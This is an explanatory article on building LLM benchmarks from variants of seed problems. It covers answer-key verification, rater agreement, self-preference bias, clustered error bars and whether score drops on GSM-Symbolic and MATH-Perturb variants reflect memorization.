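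| Ambiguity | Maya gives 18 pencils to her class and her teacher (18 in all, or 18 each?) | Several people or models solving it separately | A second reading that none of them notices |
| Impossible condition | 2 packs of 5, 18 given away | A rule in the program that draws the numbers | Nonsense that isn't numerical, or a rule that nobody thought to write |
| Changed difficulty | 7,346 packs of 1,289 pencils | Trying seed and variant on several models or people | Whether a problem that defeats them is hard or faulty |

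Templates can also lack a rule they need. Singh and colleagues found a GSM-Symbolic problem in which Andre catches 6 cod and the solver must work out what he earns by selling them all. The text gives the weights of only the first, second and last fish. Each number is plausible by itself, but the three weights cover the whole catch only if Andre catches exactly three fish.

Checking with code takes the fewest resources and is the most reliable method for arithmetic, but it can't show whether a program matches the problem's text. To test for mismatches, Cheng and colleagues had six auditors with PhDs in scientific or technical fields solve VeRA's problems without seeing the code and compare their answers with the program's. The auditors accepted all 220 competition problems that kept the seed's calculation, though 11 of these only restated the seed because the model failed to produce a working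 template.

The auditors were less satisfied with VeRA's "hardened" problems, which change the calculation and so have no known answer to test the program against. They accepted 1,733 of 2,299, or 75%, on first review. Some programs mishandled boundary cases, some problem texts could be read two ways, and some numbers made a problem trivial. All these problems had already passed the automatic checks. Repairs brought the accepted total to 2,187.

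If a problem has no known answer, a builder can have a model solve or judge it again. This check is weak evidence when the same model also wrote the problem. *VeriMath* (2026), which drafts mathematics questions for Vietnam's Grade 12, uses one model to write, check and correct each question. The model gets different instructions for each step, but they don't remove its blind spots. Teachers then review the drafts.

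VeRA also uses GPT-5 as both writer and judge for its hardened problems, but it tests the judge on every problem. GPT-5 labels an answer as correct or incorrect in five trials, two with the program's answer and three with a slightly altered one. The problem passes only if at least four labels are right, so it fails if the judge labels every answer correct. On 50 problems that people had also assessed, this rule accepted one bad problem and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five labels to be right accepted no bad problems but rejected 14 good ones.

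This check can also make the final set easier. A judge is least likely to recognize the right answer to a very hard problem, so those problems tend to drop out. Cheng and colleagues give this as one likely reason why their attempt to write harder variants of AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level problems, failed. The average accuracy of 16 models rose from 31.8% on the seeds to 44.6% on the variants.

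Using other models as solvers makes shared mistakes less likely, but those models may all have memorized the answer to a famous seed. One GSM8K problem mixes 20 litres of grape drink that is two-fifths water with 15 litres of peach drink that is four-sixths water, but 6 litres of the peach drink spill before the mixing. The mixture contains 8 + 6 = 14 litres of water. A GSM-SEM draft changed the peach drink to 60% water and moved the spill to after the mixing, so 14 was no longer right. Llama 4 Maverick still answered 14, and its working multiplied 9 litres by 2/3, the seed's fraction, which appears nowhere in the draft. Singh and colleagues found other faulty items that models answered "correctly", and they suspect memorization. A builder who relied on models to confirm the key would have kept such items.

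### How well do people agree?

Human review is the usual last resort, but reviewers can disagree about what counts as a defect. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide some of the clearest evidence of this in *BenchBench*. They asked language models to write exam questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The models worked mainly from summaries of existing benchmarks, so they wrote new questions on the same topics rather than variants of particular seeds. Automatic checks and a panel of models reduced 16,669 questions to 14,893.

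Two people then rated a sample of 150 questions, 25 written by each of six models. Both gave complete ratings for 146 questions, and five of those (3.4%) were marked as fatally flawed by at least one rater. With so few cases, the true rate for questions like these could plausibly be from about 1% to 8%.

The raters gave the same verdict on 97.3% of the questions, but raw agreement can be misleading because two people who approved everything would agree 100% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The published figures imply that the raters disagreed on four questions, so of the five questions that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only one.

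They agreed even less on five-point scales, where alpha was 0.02 for whether the answer key was correct, −0.43 for whether the question was solvable, and −0.88 for ambiguity. A negative alpha means they disagreed more than chance would predict, which can happen when raters use a scale differently. Zheng and colleagues therefore put little weight on these ratings.

The automatic checks didn't closely match the human verdicts either. They excluded 12.6% of the questions from one model, Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash, but the raters found no fatal flaws in the 22 of its questions that both raters assessed. The sample is too small to show whether the checks or the raters were right.

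Reviewers give stronger evidence when they solve a problem before seeing its answer key, as VeRA's auditors did, because their answer is an independent check on the key. A reviewer who sees a plausible answer alongside the question can easily approve it without checking carefully. Solving takes longer, though, and few people can solve the hardest problems.

### Do models score higher on tests they wrote?

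A model might find its own questions easier because they use familiar phrasing, cover topics it knows well, or have answer keys that contain its own mistakes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, tried to measure each effect. They had seven models write tests and take each other's. Since some tests are harder than others, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. A model that gets 66% when the others average 60% has a relative score of 1.10. From this they subtracted the model's relative score on a human-written test.

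On average, models gained 0.10 on mathematics tests they had written and 0.06 on language understanding tests they had written. Most of the advantage came from wrong answer keys. When a model supplied the answers to human-written mathematics questions, its relative score rose by 0.092, because it tended to repeat the same mistakes when it took the test. Its choice of topics added 0.025, measured with another model in place of human experts. The effects overlap, so they don't add up to the total.

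In one experiment, each model rephrased human-written questions while the human answers stayed unchanged. Rewording the questions gave a model an advantage of 0.021 in mathematics and 0.006 in language understanding. This suggests that a model gains little from rewording a seed if the seed's answer key is sound.

The bias can be larger when a model also grades the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate them into English, and score the translations. Each model ranked itself first on the test it wrote and graded. With three models to rank, each placed itself 0.26 to 0.55 positions higher than the other two placed it. When an independent program did the grading, this advantage fell to between 0.09 and 0.24 positions. Mathematics and programming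 tests leave less room for this bias, because translation has no single right answer and the models wrote repetitive text in these languages.

The evidence from programming mostly suggests that models gain little advantage on problems written by themselves or by models from the same company. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) used three models from different companies to write 1,800 code-completion tasks, about 600 each, and tested nine newer models. It found no significant advantage for models from the same company as the writer, after allowing for programming language, task type and other differences. The nine models also ranked in similar orders on the three sets of tasks, with correlations of at least 0.91. *UniCode* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.984 between scores on problems written by o4-mini and those written by DeepSeek-R1. o4-mini scored slightly lower on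 its own problems (66.9%) than on DeepSeek-R1's (70.2%).

*AutoCodeBench* (2025) used DeepSeek models to write and criticize its programming problems. Its developers suspect a bias towards DeepSeek models but consider it minimal. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), which tests whether models can spot anomalies in text, none of the four model families that generated tests came first on its own test.

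Raw score differences can be misleading about whether models have an advantage on questions written by their own family. On English computer science questions in BenchBench, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's questions than on others, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own. Zheng and colleagues point out that a family that writes harder questions will appear to do badly on its own test even if it has an advantage there.

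Comparing each model's results on seeds and variants partly avoids this problem. GPT-5 wrote VeRA's main variants of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, and a program supplied the answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 15.3 points from seeds to variants, close to the average fall of 14.2 for all 16 models. Three of the five models that wrote GSM-SEM's variants (GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout) were also tested. Their accuracy fell by 3.8 to 3.9 points in the main setting, against an average of 4.0, so helping to write the variants gave them no visible advantage.

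## How should scores on groups of variants be calculated?

An evaluator learns less from ten variants of the pencil problem than from ten unrelated problems, because a model will solve nearly all the variants if it has the method and almost none if it doesn't. The usual formulas for a score's precision assume that every item is an independent draw, so they overstate the precision of a score on variants.

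### How many items is a family worth?

Statisticians measure how far the results within a family go together with a correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between families:

ρ = variance between families / (variance between families + variance within families)

Suppose a model solves 80% of all variants. If it solves every variant in 80 of 100 families and none in the other 20, ρ is 1. If it has an 80% chance of solving each variant in every family, ρ is 0. If it solves every variant in two-thirds of the families and has a 40% chance of solving each variant in the rest, ρ is 0.5.

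Now take m families of k variants each, and let v be the variance of a single result. If the results were independent, the number of correct answers in one family would have a variance of kv. Correlation adds ρv for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of variants, which brings the total to kv(1 + (k − 1)ρ). The variance of the average score is therefore 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items, a multiple that statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective number of items:

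effective number = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Mirzadeh and colleagues' GSM-Symbolic has 100 families of 50 variants, or 5,000 items in total. If ρ, the correlation between results within a family, is 0.5, these count as 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 196 independent items. At ρ = 0.1 they count as about 847. For a model with 80% accuracy, if the items are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000), or 0.57 points. At ρ = 0.5 it is about 2.9 points, so the 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors each way, widens from roughly 79–81% to 74–86%.

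Extra variants soon stop helping. With 100 families at ρ = 0.5, ten variants of each are worth 182 independent items and fifty are worth 196, so the last 4,000 items add the equivalent of 14. The total can never pass m/ρ, which is 200 here. Spreading the same 5,000 items over 200 families of 25 would give 385. (The Vendi score, a measure of diversity, is also an "effective number", but it depends on how similar the items are, not on a model's results.)

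In practice ρ can be very high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of its rules. Across 30 models, ρ ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, so roughly 5,200 questions gave about as much information as 127 to 133 independent ones. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation widened the 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

### Error bars for families

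An evaluator doesn't need to know ρ to get the error right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each item's score, adds up these differences within each family, and squares each family's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of those squares, divided by the number of items, n:

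SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over families ( Σ over items (score − average) )² ]

The differences within a family add up to a large total if the model solves every variant, because they all have the same sign, but partly cancel if it solves some and fails others. When all families are the same size, the method amounts to treating each family's average as one observation. For the model with ρ = 0.5 above, the 100 family averages have a standard deviation of about 28.6 points, and dividing by √100 gives the same 2.9 points as before.

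Miller calculated clustered standard errors for real results from Anthropic's models. One of the tests, MGSM, has 2,500 questions in 250 families of reworded variants. Each family is one grade-school mathematics problem translated into several languages. The clustered standard error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 from the ordinary formula, which implies a ρ of about 0.28 and an effective number of about 700 questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

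The other common method, the cluster bootstrap, resamples whole families of variants. From 100 families, a computer draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every variant in each family it draws. It recalculates the score, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This works even for scores with no convenient formula for the interval. Drawing individual items instead would treat related variants as independent, which is the error the evaluator wanted to avoid.

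Both methods need a reasonable number of families. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that they underestimate error when there are few families, and many benchmarks draw their problems from only 2 to 10 sources. A thousand variants made from five seeds still form only five families, and no formula can make up for having so few.

When the evaluator doesn't know which items belong together, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups them by their embeddings and fits a statistical model in which all items in a group share one chance of success. A re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic used a related technique, a mixed model with the templates as known groups. The assumption of a shared chance is doubtful for method-changing variants, since Huang and colleagues found that the embeddings of these variants were very close to those of their seeds, so the two would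 probably be grouped together. A builder who made the variants already knows the groups and doesn't need to infer them.

### Comparing two models

When two models take the same test, an evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and apply the clustered formula to the differences. In an invented example from Miller, two models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM, with clustered standard errors of 1.6 and 1.5 points. If they had taken separate tests, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Pairing the results reduces it to 1.7, because the models tend to miss the same questions. The 2.7-point gap could still be due to chance.

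Pairing can also remove much of the correlation within families. If both models fail every variant in a family, the difference between their scores is zero on each one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and found a median correlation of only 0.001 between score differences on questions in the same subject. But with about 859 questions per subject, the median design effect was still 1.88, enough to cut the effective number of questions almost in half. For one pair of models, the design effect was 31.5 because the gap between them came mostly from particular subjects.

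A school subject is a much looser group than the variants of one seed, so 0.001 would be an optimistic guess for a set of templates. The ±7.5 points in *DiagnosticIQ* apply to a single model's score. But because of pairing, that interval can't show whether the three leading models, which scored within a point of each other, really differ.

The design effect also helps a builder decide how many seeds to buy. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. If the per-question differences have a ρ of 0.1, the builder needs about 272 families of 5 (1,360 items) or 115 families of 50 (5,750 items). The larger test may well be cheaper if each seed costs hundreds of dollars and a template can generate the rest of its family. But ρ is hard to know beforehand. *How Many Sources,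 Not Just How Many Problems* cites simulations of cluster-randomized trials (which assign whole groups of people to a treatment) in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate ρ well.

### Average, worst set or all correct?

On a test with five variants of each seed, an evaluator can report the average score over all variants. The evaluator can also split the test into five parallel sets, each with one variant of every seed, and report the lowest score among the sets. A third option is to give the model credit for a seed only when it solves all five variants. The table compares two models that each solve 90% of the variants on a test with 100 seeds.

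| | Errors fall at random | Errors hit whole families |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all variants | 90% | 90% |
| Standard error of that average | 1.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Worst of the five sets (typical result) | 86.5% | 90% |
| All five variants correct | 59% | 90% |

The 59% is 0.9 to the fifth power. The model in the right-hand column has no such drop, because it solves every variant in 90 families and none in the other ten. Its behaviour is more predictable, but its average is a less precise estimate of how it would do on new seeds, because it rests on only 100 independent results.

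The average score across variants is the best estimate of the chance that a model will solve another problem of the same kind. It is also the right score to compare with accuracy on the seeds, because adding variants doesn't systematically raise or lower it.

The score on the worst set is harder to interpret, because a benchmark's builder can lower it just by drawing more sets. If scores on the sets vary by chance alone, the lowest of five will typically be 1.2 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of fifty about 2.2.

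For example, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* puts the range of scores over Mirzadeh and colleagues' 50 sets at about 69% to 81% for Llama3-8B and 91% to 98% for GPT-4o, both models from 2024. These ranges span about 12 and 7 points, but would span around 19 and 10 if every error were independent. They are probably narrower because all 50 sets use the same 100 templates, and a template that a model always solves, or always fails, adds nothing to the differences between sets.

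Working backwards from the two ranges gives a ρ of very roughly 0.6 for Llama3-8B and 0.5 for GPT-4o. The spread between sets measures how far a published score could have differed if the builder had drawn other numbers for the same templates. A narrow spread doesn't show that the average is precise, because it may mean that results within each family are highly correlated, in which case a different choice of seeds could move the score substantially.

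All-correct scoring is useful for testing whether a model can be relied on, or for ruling out lucky guesses. A model that guesses small whole numbers and is right one time in five will solve all five variants of a seed about once in 3,000 tries. But like the score on the worst set, the all-correct score depends on the number of variants. A model that makes random errors on 10% of items scores 59% with five variants per seed and 35% with ten, so all-correct scores aren't comparable between tests that use different numbers of variants per seed.

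### All-correct scoring in practice

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, applied this rule to three sets of American competition problems. They made templates from 37 of the 40 problems in AMC23, 24 of the 30 in AIME24 and 25 of the 30 in AIME25, and worked out the general answers by hand. For example, one AMC23 problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. The template replaces each 1 with a. The region consists of four diamonds, each of area 2a², so the answer changes from 8 to 8a². Each template has up to five variants.

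Some templates change the problem without changing the answer. One problem asks for the angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3, and its template varies both slopes but keeps the angle at 45°. A model that remembers the original answer will get every variant right, so all-correct scoring can't distinguish it from a model that solves each one.

The researchers tested 13 models. These are some of their results on AIME25, in percent:

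| Model | Original problems | Average over variants | All variants correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 32.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

Yao and colleagues report average relative falls of 47.9% on AMC23, 58.8% on AIME24 and 72.9% on AIME25 for the six smallest models. These figures compare ordinary accuracy on the originals with all-correct scores on the variants. If the average over variants replaces the all-correct score, the same models fall by only 15%, 16% and 14%. Most of the reported drop therefore comes from the stricter rule, which would lower the score of any model that makes occasional mistakes. It would be fairer to ask each original question five times and give credit only if all five answers are correct.

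The all-correct scores are still informative when compared with the averages. DeepSeek-R1 solved 75.2% of the AIME25 variants. If its errors had been spread randomly, its all-correct score would have been about 33%, counting the five problems without templates as single items. Its actual score was 61.3%, so its errors were concentrated in certain families.

The error bars in this study show how much a model's answers vary from run to run, but not how much its score would change with different problems. Yao and colleagues collected several answers to each variant and repeatedly drew one of them at random to recalculate the score, keeping the same problems every time. For DAPO-Qwen-32B, this gave a standard deviation of 2.4 points on AIME25. With only 30 problems, the standard error for competition problems in general could be as large as 7.5 points.

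*Humanity's First Exam* tests newer models on easier questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the exam's intervals come from resampling its 136 families 10,000 times. When the five best models had to get all four variants in a family right on every attempt, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, around the 85.8% average mentioned earlier.

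Kelly and colleagues compare this with a lenient score that allows a model several attempts and needs only one success. All five models reached 100% on the lenient score, so they could do the tasks but didn't do them every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. However, an easy question qualified as a seed only if at least one of five calibration models failed it at least once in four attempts, so the scores probably understate the models' reliability on everyday questions in general.

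Faulty items lower an all-correct score far more than they lower an average. In one set of GSM-SEM variants, reviewers rejected 3.9% of the items. If those items had been kept, a perfect model would have averaged about 96%. With the faults spread at random over families of five, its all-correct score would have been only 82%.

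## What does a lower score on variants show?

Suppose a model solves 87% of a set of seeds but only 79% of their value variants. The usual argument that it memorized some of the seeds is that seeds and variants need the same methods, so they should be equally hard, but only the seeds could have been in its training data because the variants are new. On this argument, memorization must account for the 8-point difference.

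A lower score on variants can have causes other than memorization. The variants may be harder because they have longer numbers, or they may contain an ambiguity that nobody noticed. The builder may have kept only the variants that models tend to miss. With only 100 seeds, the gap between seed and variant scores may also be partly due to chance. "Memorization" is also ambiguous, since it can mean recalling a seed's answer or reusing its method where the method no longer works.

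### GSM-Symbolic in 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on 100 GSM8K seeds and the 5,000 value variants made from them. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88.0% on the seeds to 82.1% on the variants, and the older Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4%. GPT-4o scored almost the same on both (95.0% and 94.9%), and OpenAI's o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. The researchers suggested that some seeds had leaked into training data. They also hypothesized that the models of the time could not reason logically and were imitating solution steps from their training data.

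When names and numbers were varied separately, new names alone left scores close to those on the seeds, while new numbers lowered them more. Changing a name changes neither the answer nor the arithmetic, so a model that remembers answers and a model that is bad at arithmetic would both show this pattern.

GSM-Symbolic also includes longer versions of its problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The first longer version adds a third rate, and the second also adds a discount on large bills. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one added clause and 44.8% with two. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0% on the same three levels, so even in 2024 the added clauses did not lower every model's accuracy.

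Some of the published scores look like copying errors. Developers often release a base model, which continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which follows requests. For five such pairs, the results list the same average and spread on the variants for both versions. As a result, the base models' scores appear to fall by 24.4 points for Gemma-7B and rise by 13.6 for Llama3-8B.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights and 2 to 27 billion parameters. Both anomalies disappeared. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

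| Model | Seeds, 2024 | Variants, 2024 | Seeds, rerun | Variants, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 50.0 | 25.6 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.0 | 74.6 | 55.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 86.0 | 82.6 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 60.0 | 39.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 79.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 33.0 | 35.5 |

In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and scores fell by 5.3 points on average. Długosz and colleagues think the differences between the two runs come mainly from changed model versions and perhaps from small prompt details.

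### Could the drop be chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average score over their 50 sets of variants differed from the score on the seeds. They treated the seed score as exact, although it comes from only 100 problems. For the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B, scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so their average had a standard error of only 0.4 points. That average was 7.9 points below the seed score, which by this test is overwhelming evidence of a difference.

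But the seeds are also just one set of 100 problems. If they were a typical draw from the templates, their score would vary as much as any other set's, and the fall would be 2.6 standard deviations, which is still unusual but much less extreme. For Phi-3.5-mini, it would be 1.7 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

The ICLR Blogposts critique made a related objection. Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a grade-school problem will solve every version of it and someone who doesn't will fail every version, so there should be almost no random variation. A model that solves a problem and then fails it under new names doesn't meet that standard. This is a reasonable complaint about reliability, but it doesn't show that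 the model remembered the seeds, because a model that made random mistakes equally often on seeds and variants wouldn't meet the standard either.

Długosz and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 0 for a seed and 1 for a variant, and u is an adjustment for the template, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The odds ratio, e raised to the power β₁, is 1 if variants are as hard as their seeds. If the odds ratio is 0.5 and the model has an 80% chance of solving a seed, its odds are 4 to 1 on the seed and 2 to 1 on a variant of it, which is a 67% chance.

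They estimated the odds ratio for each of the 20 language models 2,000 times, resampling whole templates each time. Eight models had a statistically significant fall, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. About one false alarm is expected in 20 such tests. After they corrected for this, only Phi-2's fall remained significant, with an odds ratio of 0.23 and a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.39.

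The other models may also have had real drops, because with 100 seeds this test can reliably detect only large effects. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3, for example, lost 6.7 points, and even that drop was not significant at the 5% level.

The 19 falls out of 20 are not strong evidence of contamination, because all the models took the same 100 seeds. If those seeds happen to be a little easier than the usual problem from their templates, nearly every model will score lower on the variants, whether or not it has seen the seeds. Testing more models can't solve this problem. Using more seeds would reduce the effect of chance, but would not help if the templates systematically produce harder problems.

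### Larger numbers

GSM-Symbolic's templates do seem to produce harder problems in one respect. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the numbers close to those in GSM8K, but Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers printed in both sets of problems and found that the numbers in the variants were larger. At the size cutoff where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers at or below the cutoff is 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

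To see whether this mattered, they calculated a "digit load" for each problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

For Maya's pencil problem, with 5, 12 and 18, γ is about 3.0. For Omar's variant, with 7, 15 and 24, it is about 3.4. Making one of the numbers ten times larger adds 1. They then added γ, measured from its average, to the statistical model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + β₂γ + u

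Now β₁ measures how much harder variants are than seeds with the same digit load. The table shows the odds ratio before and after this adjustment for the eight models whose scores fell significantly.

| Model | Before | After | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, instruction-tuned | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| Gemma-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
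| Gemma-2B | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama3-8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |

After the adjustment, half the falls were no longer significant, but larger numbers don't fully explain any of the falls, because no odds ratio reached 1. On the statistical model's logarithmic scale, the adjustment removed about half of Phi-3.5-mini's fall, 40% of Mistral's, and a fifth of Gemma-7B's and Gemma-2B's. These shares are rough because each odds ratio has a wide margin of error.

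Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic could not be the main cause. They extracted the calculations from the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. This small difference adds up because most problems need several calculations. If a problem needs four, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the model would get all four right 95.7% of the time at its GSM8K rate and 93.4% at its GSM-Symbolic rate. That gap of 2.3 points is about two-thirds of the drop in the model's score in the rerun, but less than a third of the drop in 2024.

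A more direct way to test for arithmetic trouble is to let a computer do the arithmetic. In the standard GSM8K prompt, a model sees eight worked examples before the problem. Długosz and colleagues rewrote these examples as short Python programs, so that the model would also answer with a program, and then ran that program. With the standard prompt, Phi-2 scored 20.3 points lower on the variants than on the original problems. With one version of the code prompt it scored 3.6 points higher on the variants, and with the other it scored 2.2 points lower. When the examples were reworded but kept in English, its score still fell by 8.0 or 17.0 points, depending on the wording. Phi-2's trouble with the variants therefore seems to have been mostly arithmetic.

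Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B are better candidates for memorization. With the standard prompt, larger numbers had no clear effect on either model, and Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for their lower scores on variants except patterns learned in training. However, neither drop was statistically significant with any other prompt, and memorization makes it hard to explain how Gemma2-9B's drop shrank. When the worked examples had headings for the given facts, the question and the solution, its score rose from 69.0% to 72.0% on the seeds and from 61.1% to 71.2% on the variants. The clearer layout almost closed the gap without lowering the seed score. The researchers accept that the models may just be very sensitive to format.

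### Is an irrelevant clause really irrelevant?

The largest drops in accuracy in the 2024 study came from GSM-NoOp, a separate test in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that was not supposed to affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on ordinary variants to 63.1% on GSM-NoOp, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%.

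The small kiwis still count toward the total, so 185 is wrong if the question is read literally. But school problems rarely include a number for no reason, and a solver might guess that the small ones should be left out. A low score on such problems could come from poor reasoning or from a reasonable guess about an unclear question.

Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the clauses, so nobody else can check how many were unclear. For a replication in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, of which 945 were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. It accepted, for example, a clause offering a discount on orders larger than the one in the problem. It rejected a clause saying that three of a basketball player's baskets were later ruled to be worth two points instead of three, which could easily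 change the total.

The replication tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set of clauses, it reproduced the large falls of 2024. On the 117 clauses that passed the audit, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, a loss statistically indistinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o result is the most relevant to the original test, because the replication used the version from August 2024. Ambiguity may therefore have caused much of the fall in that test too.

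This result calls for caution, partly because the auditors differed in how many clauses they passed. GPT-5.5 passed 12% and a second auditor, Claude Opus, passed 36%, although the drop vanished whichever auditor chose the clauses. A language model may also pass the clauses that are easiest for language models to ignore, which would make the remaining test too easy. With only 117 problems, the test could also miss a real drop of a few points.

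Ambiguity doesn't explain every mistake from 2024 either. In one GSM-NoOp problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the added clause says that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

An ambiguity can also lower scores on variants when the seed is just as unclear. In a GSM-Symbolic problem about hiring a car for five paid hours, the first hour costs $13 and each hour after that is "twice the cost". The total is $117 if every later hour costs $26, but $403 if the price keeps doubling. A model that saw the seed and its answer in training could know which reading the author intended, and a model that didn't would have to guess. (Phi-2 chose doubling and was still adding hours past the fortieth.)

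### Training seeds as a control

A better way to isolate memory is to compare seeds that a model has probably trained on with similar seeds that it probably hasn't. Developers are free to train on MATH's training set but are supposed to keep its test set out of training. Huang and colleagues took 164 of MATH-Perturb's seeds from the training set and 115 from the test set, and tested 18 models released by early 2025. If larger numbers or unclear wording caused the falls in score, the falls should be about the same size in both groups, whereas falls caused by memory should occur mainly in the training group.

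The table shows the average fall over the 18 models, calculated from their published scores.

| | Training seeds | Test seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fall on value variants | 4.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Fall on method-changing variants | 21.0 points | 18.2 points |

For value variants, almost all of the drop in score comes from the training seeds, as we would expect if models had memorized them. Much of it comes from one model, MetaMath-13B, whose developers made its training data by rewriting problems from the MATH and GSM8K training sets. It solved 32.3% of the training seeds but only 7.3% of their value variants, while its score on the test seeds rose from 5.2% to 7.8% when they were varied. These results are hard to explain without memorization, because the model did much better on problems it had trained on, and slight changes to those problems removed the advantage.

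Without MetaMath, the average fall on training seeds is 3.0 points. Among strong models, o1-mini and o1-preview each fell by only 0.6 points, while two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell by 4.9 and 5.5. Since all the models were tested on the same 279 seeds, luck in the choice of seeds could also explain some of the difference between the two groups.

A model may have learned from the seeds even if its score falls only slightly on their variants. Llama-3.1-8B solved 45.1% of the training seeds and 35.4% of their value variants, but only 24.4% of the test seeds and 26.1% of their value variants. Its score was about 9 points higher on the value variants of training seeds than on those of test seeds. The training seeds don't seem to be easier, because Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well on both groups. Llama had probably learned methods from the training set that also worked on the variants.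 A fall on value variants therefore measures only the part of a model's advantage on the seeds that doesn't carry over to the variants.

### How much is just harder problems?

All 18 models did worse on the method-changing variants than on the seeds, by 5 to 32 points (20 on average). Huang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to what they describe as a new form of memorization, in which a model applies a technique it learned in training without checking whether it still fits.

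The comparison between training and test seeds suggests that memorization explains the smaller part of the fall. Scores fell by 18.2 points on variants of test seeds and by about 3 points more on variants of training seeds. Some of the 18.2 points could still come from memorization, since test problems leak and a model can learn a standard technique from many sources. But the annotators wrote these variants to require harder methods, so any solver would be expected to score much lower on them.

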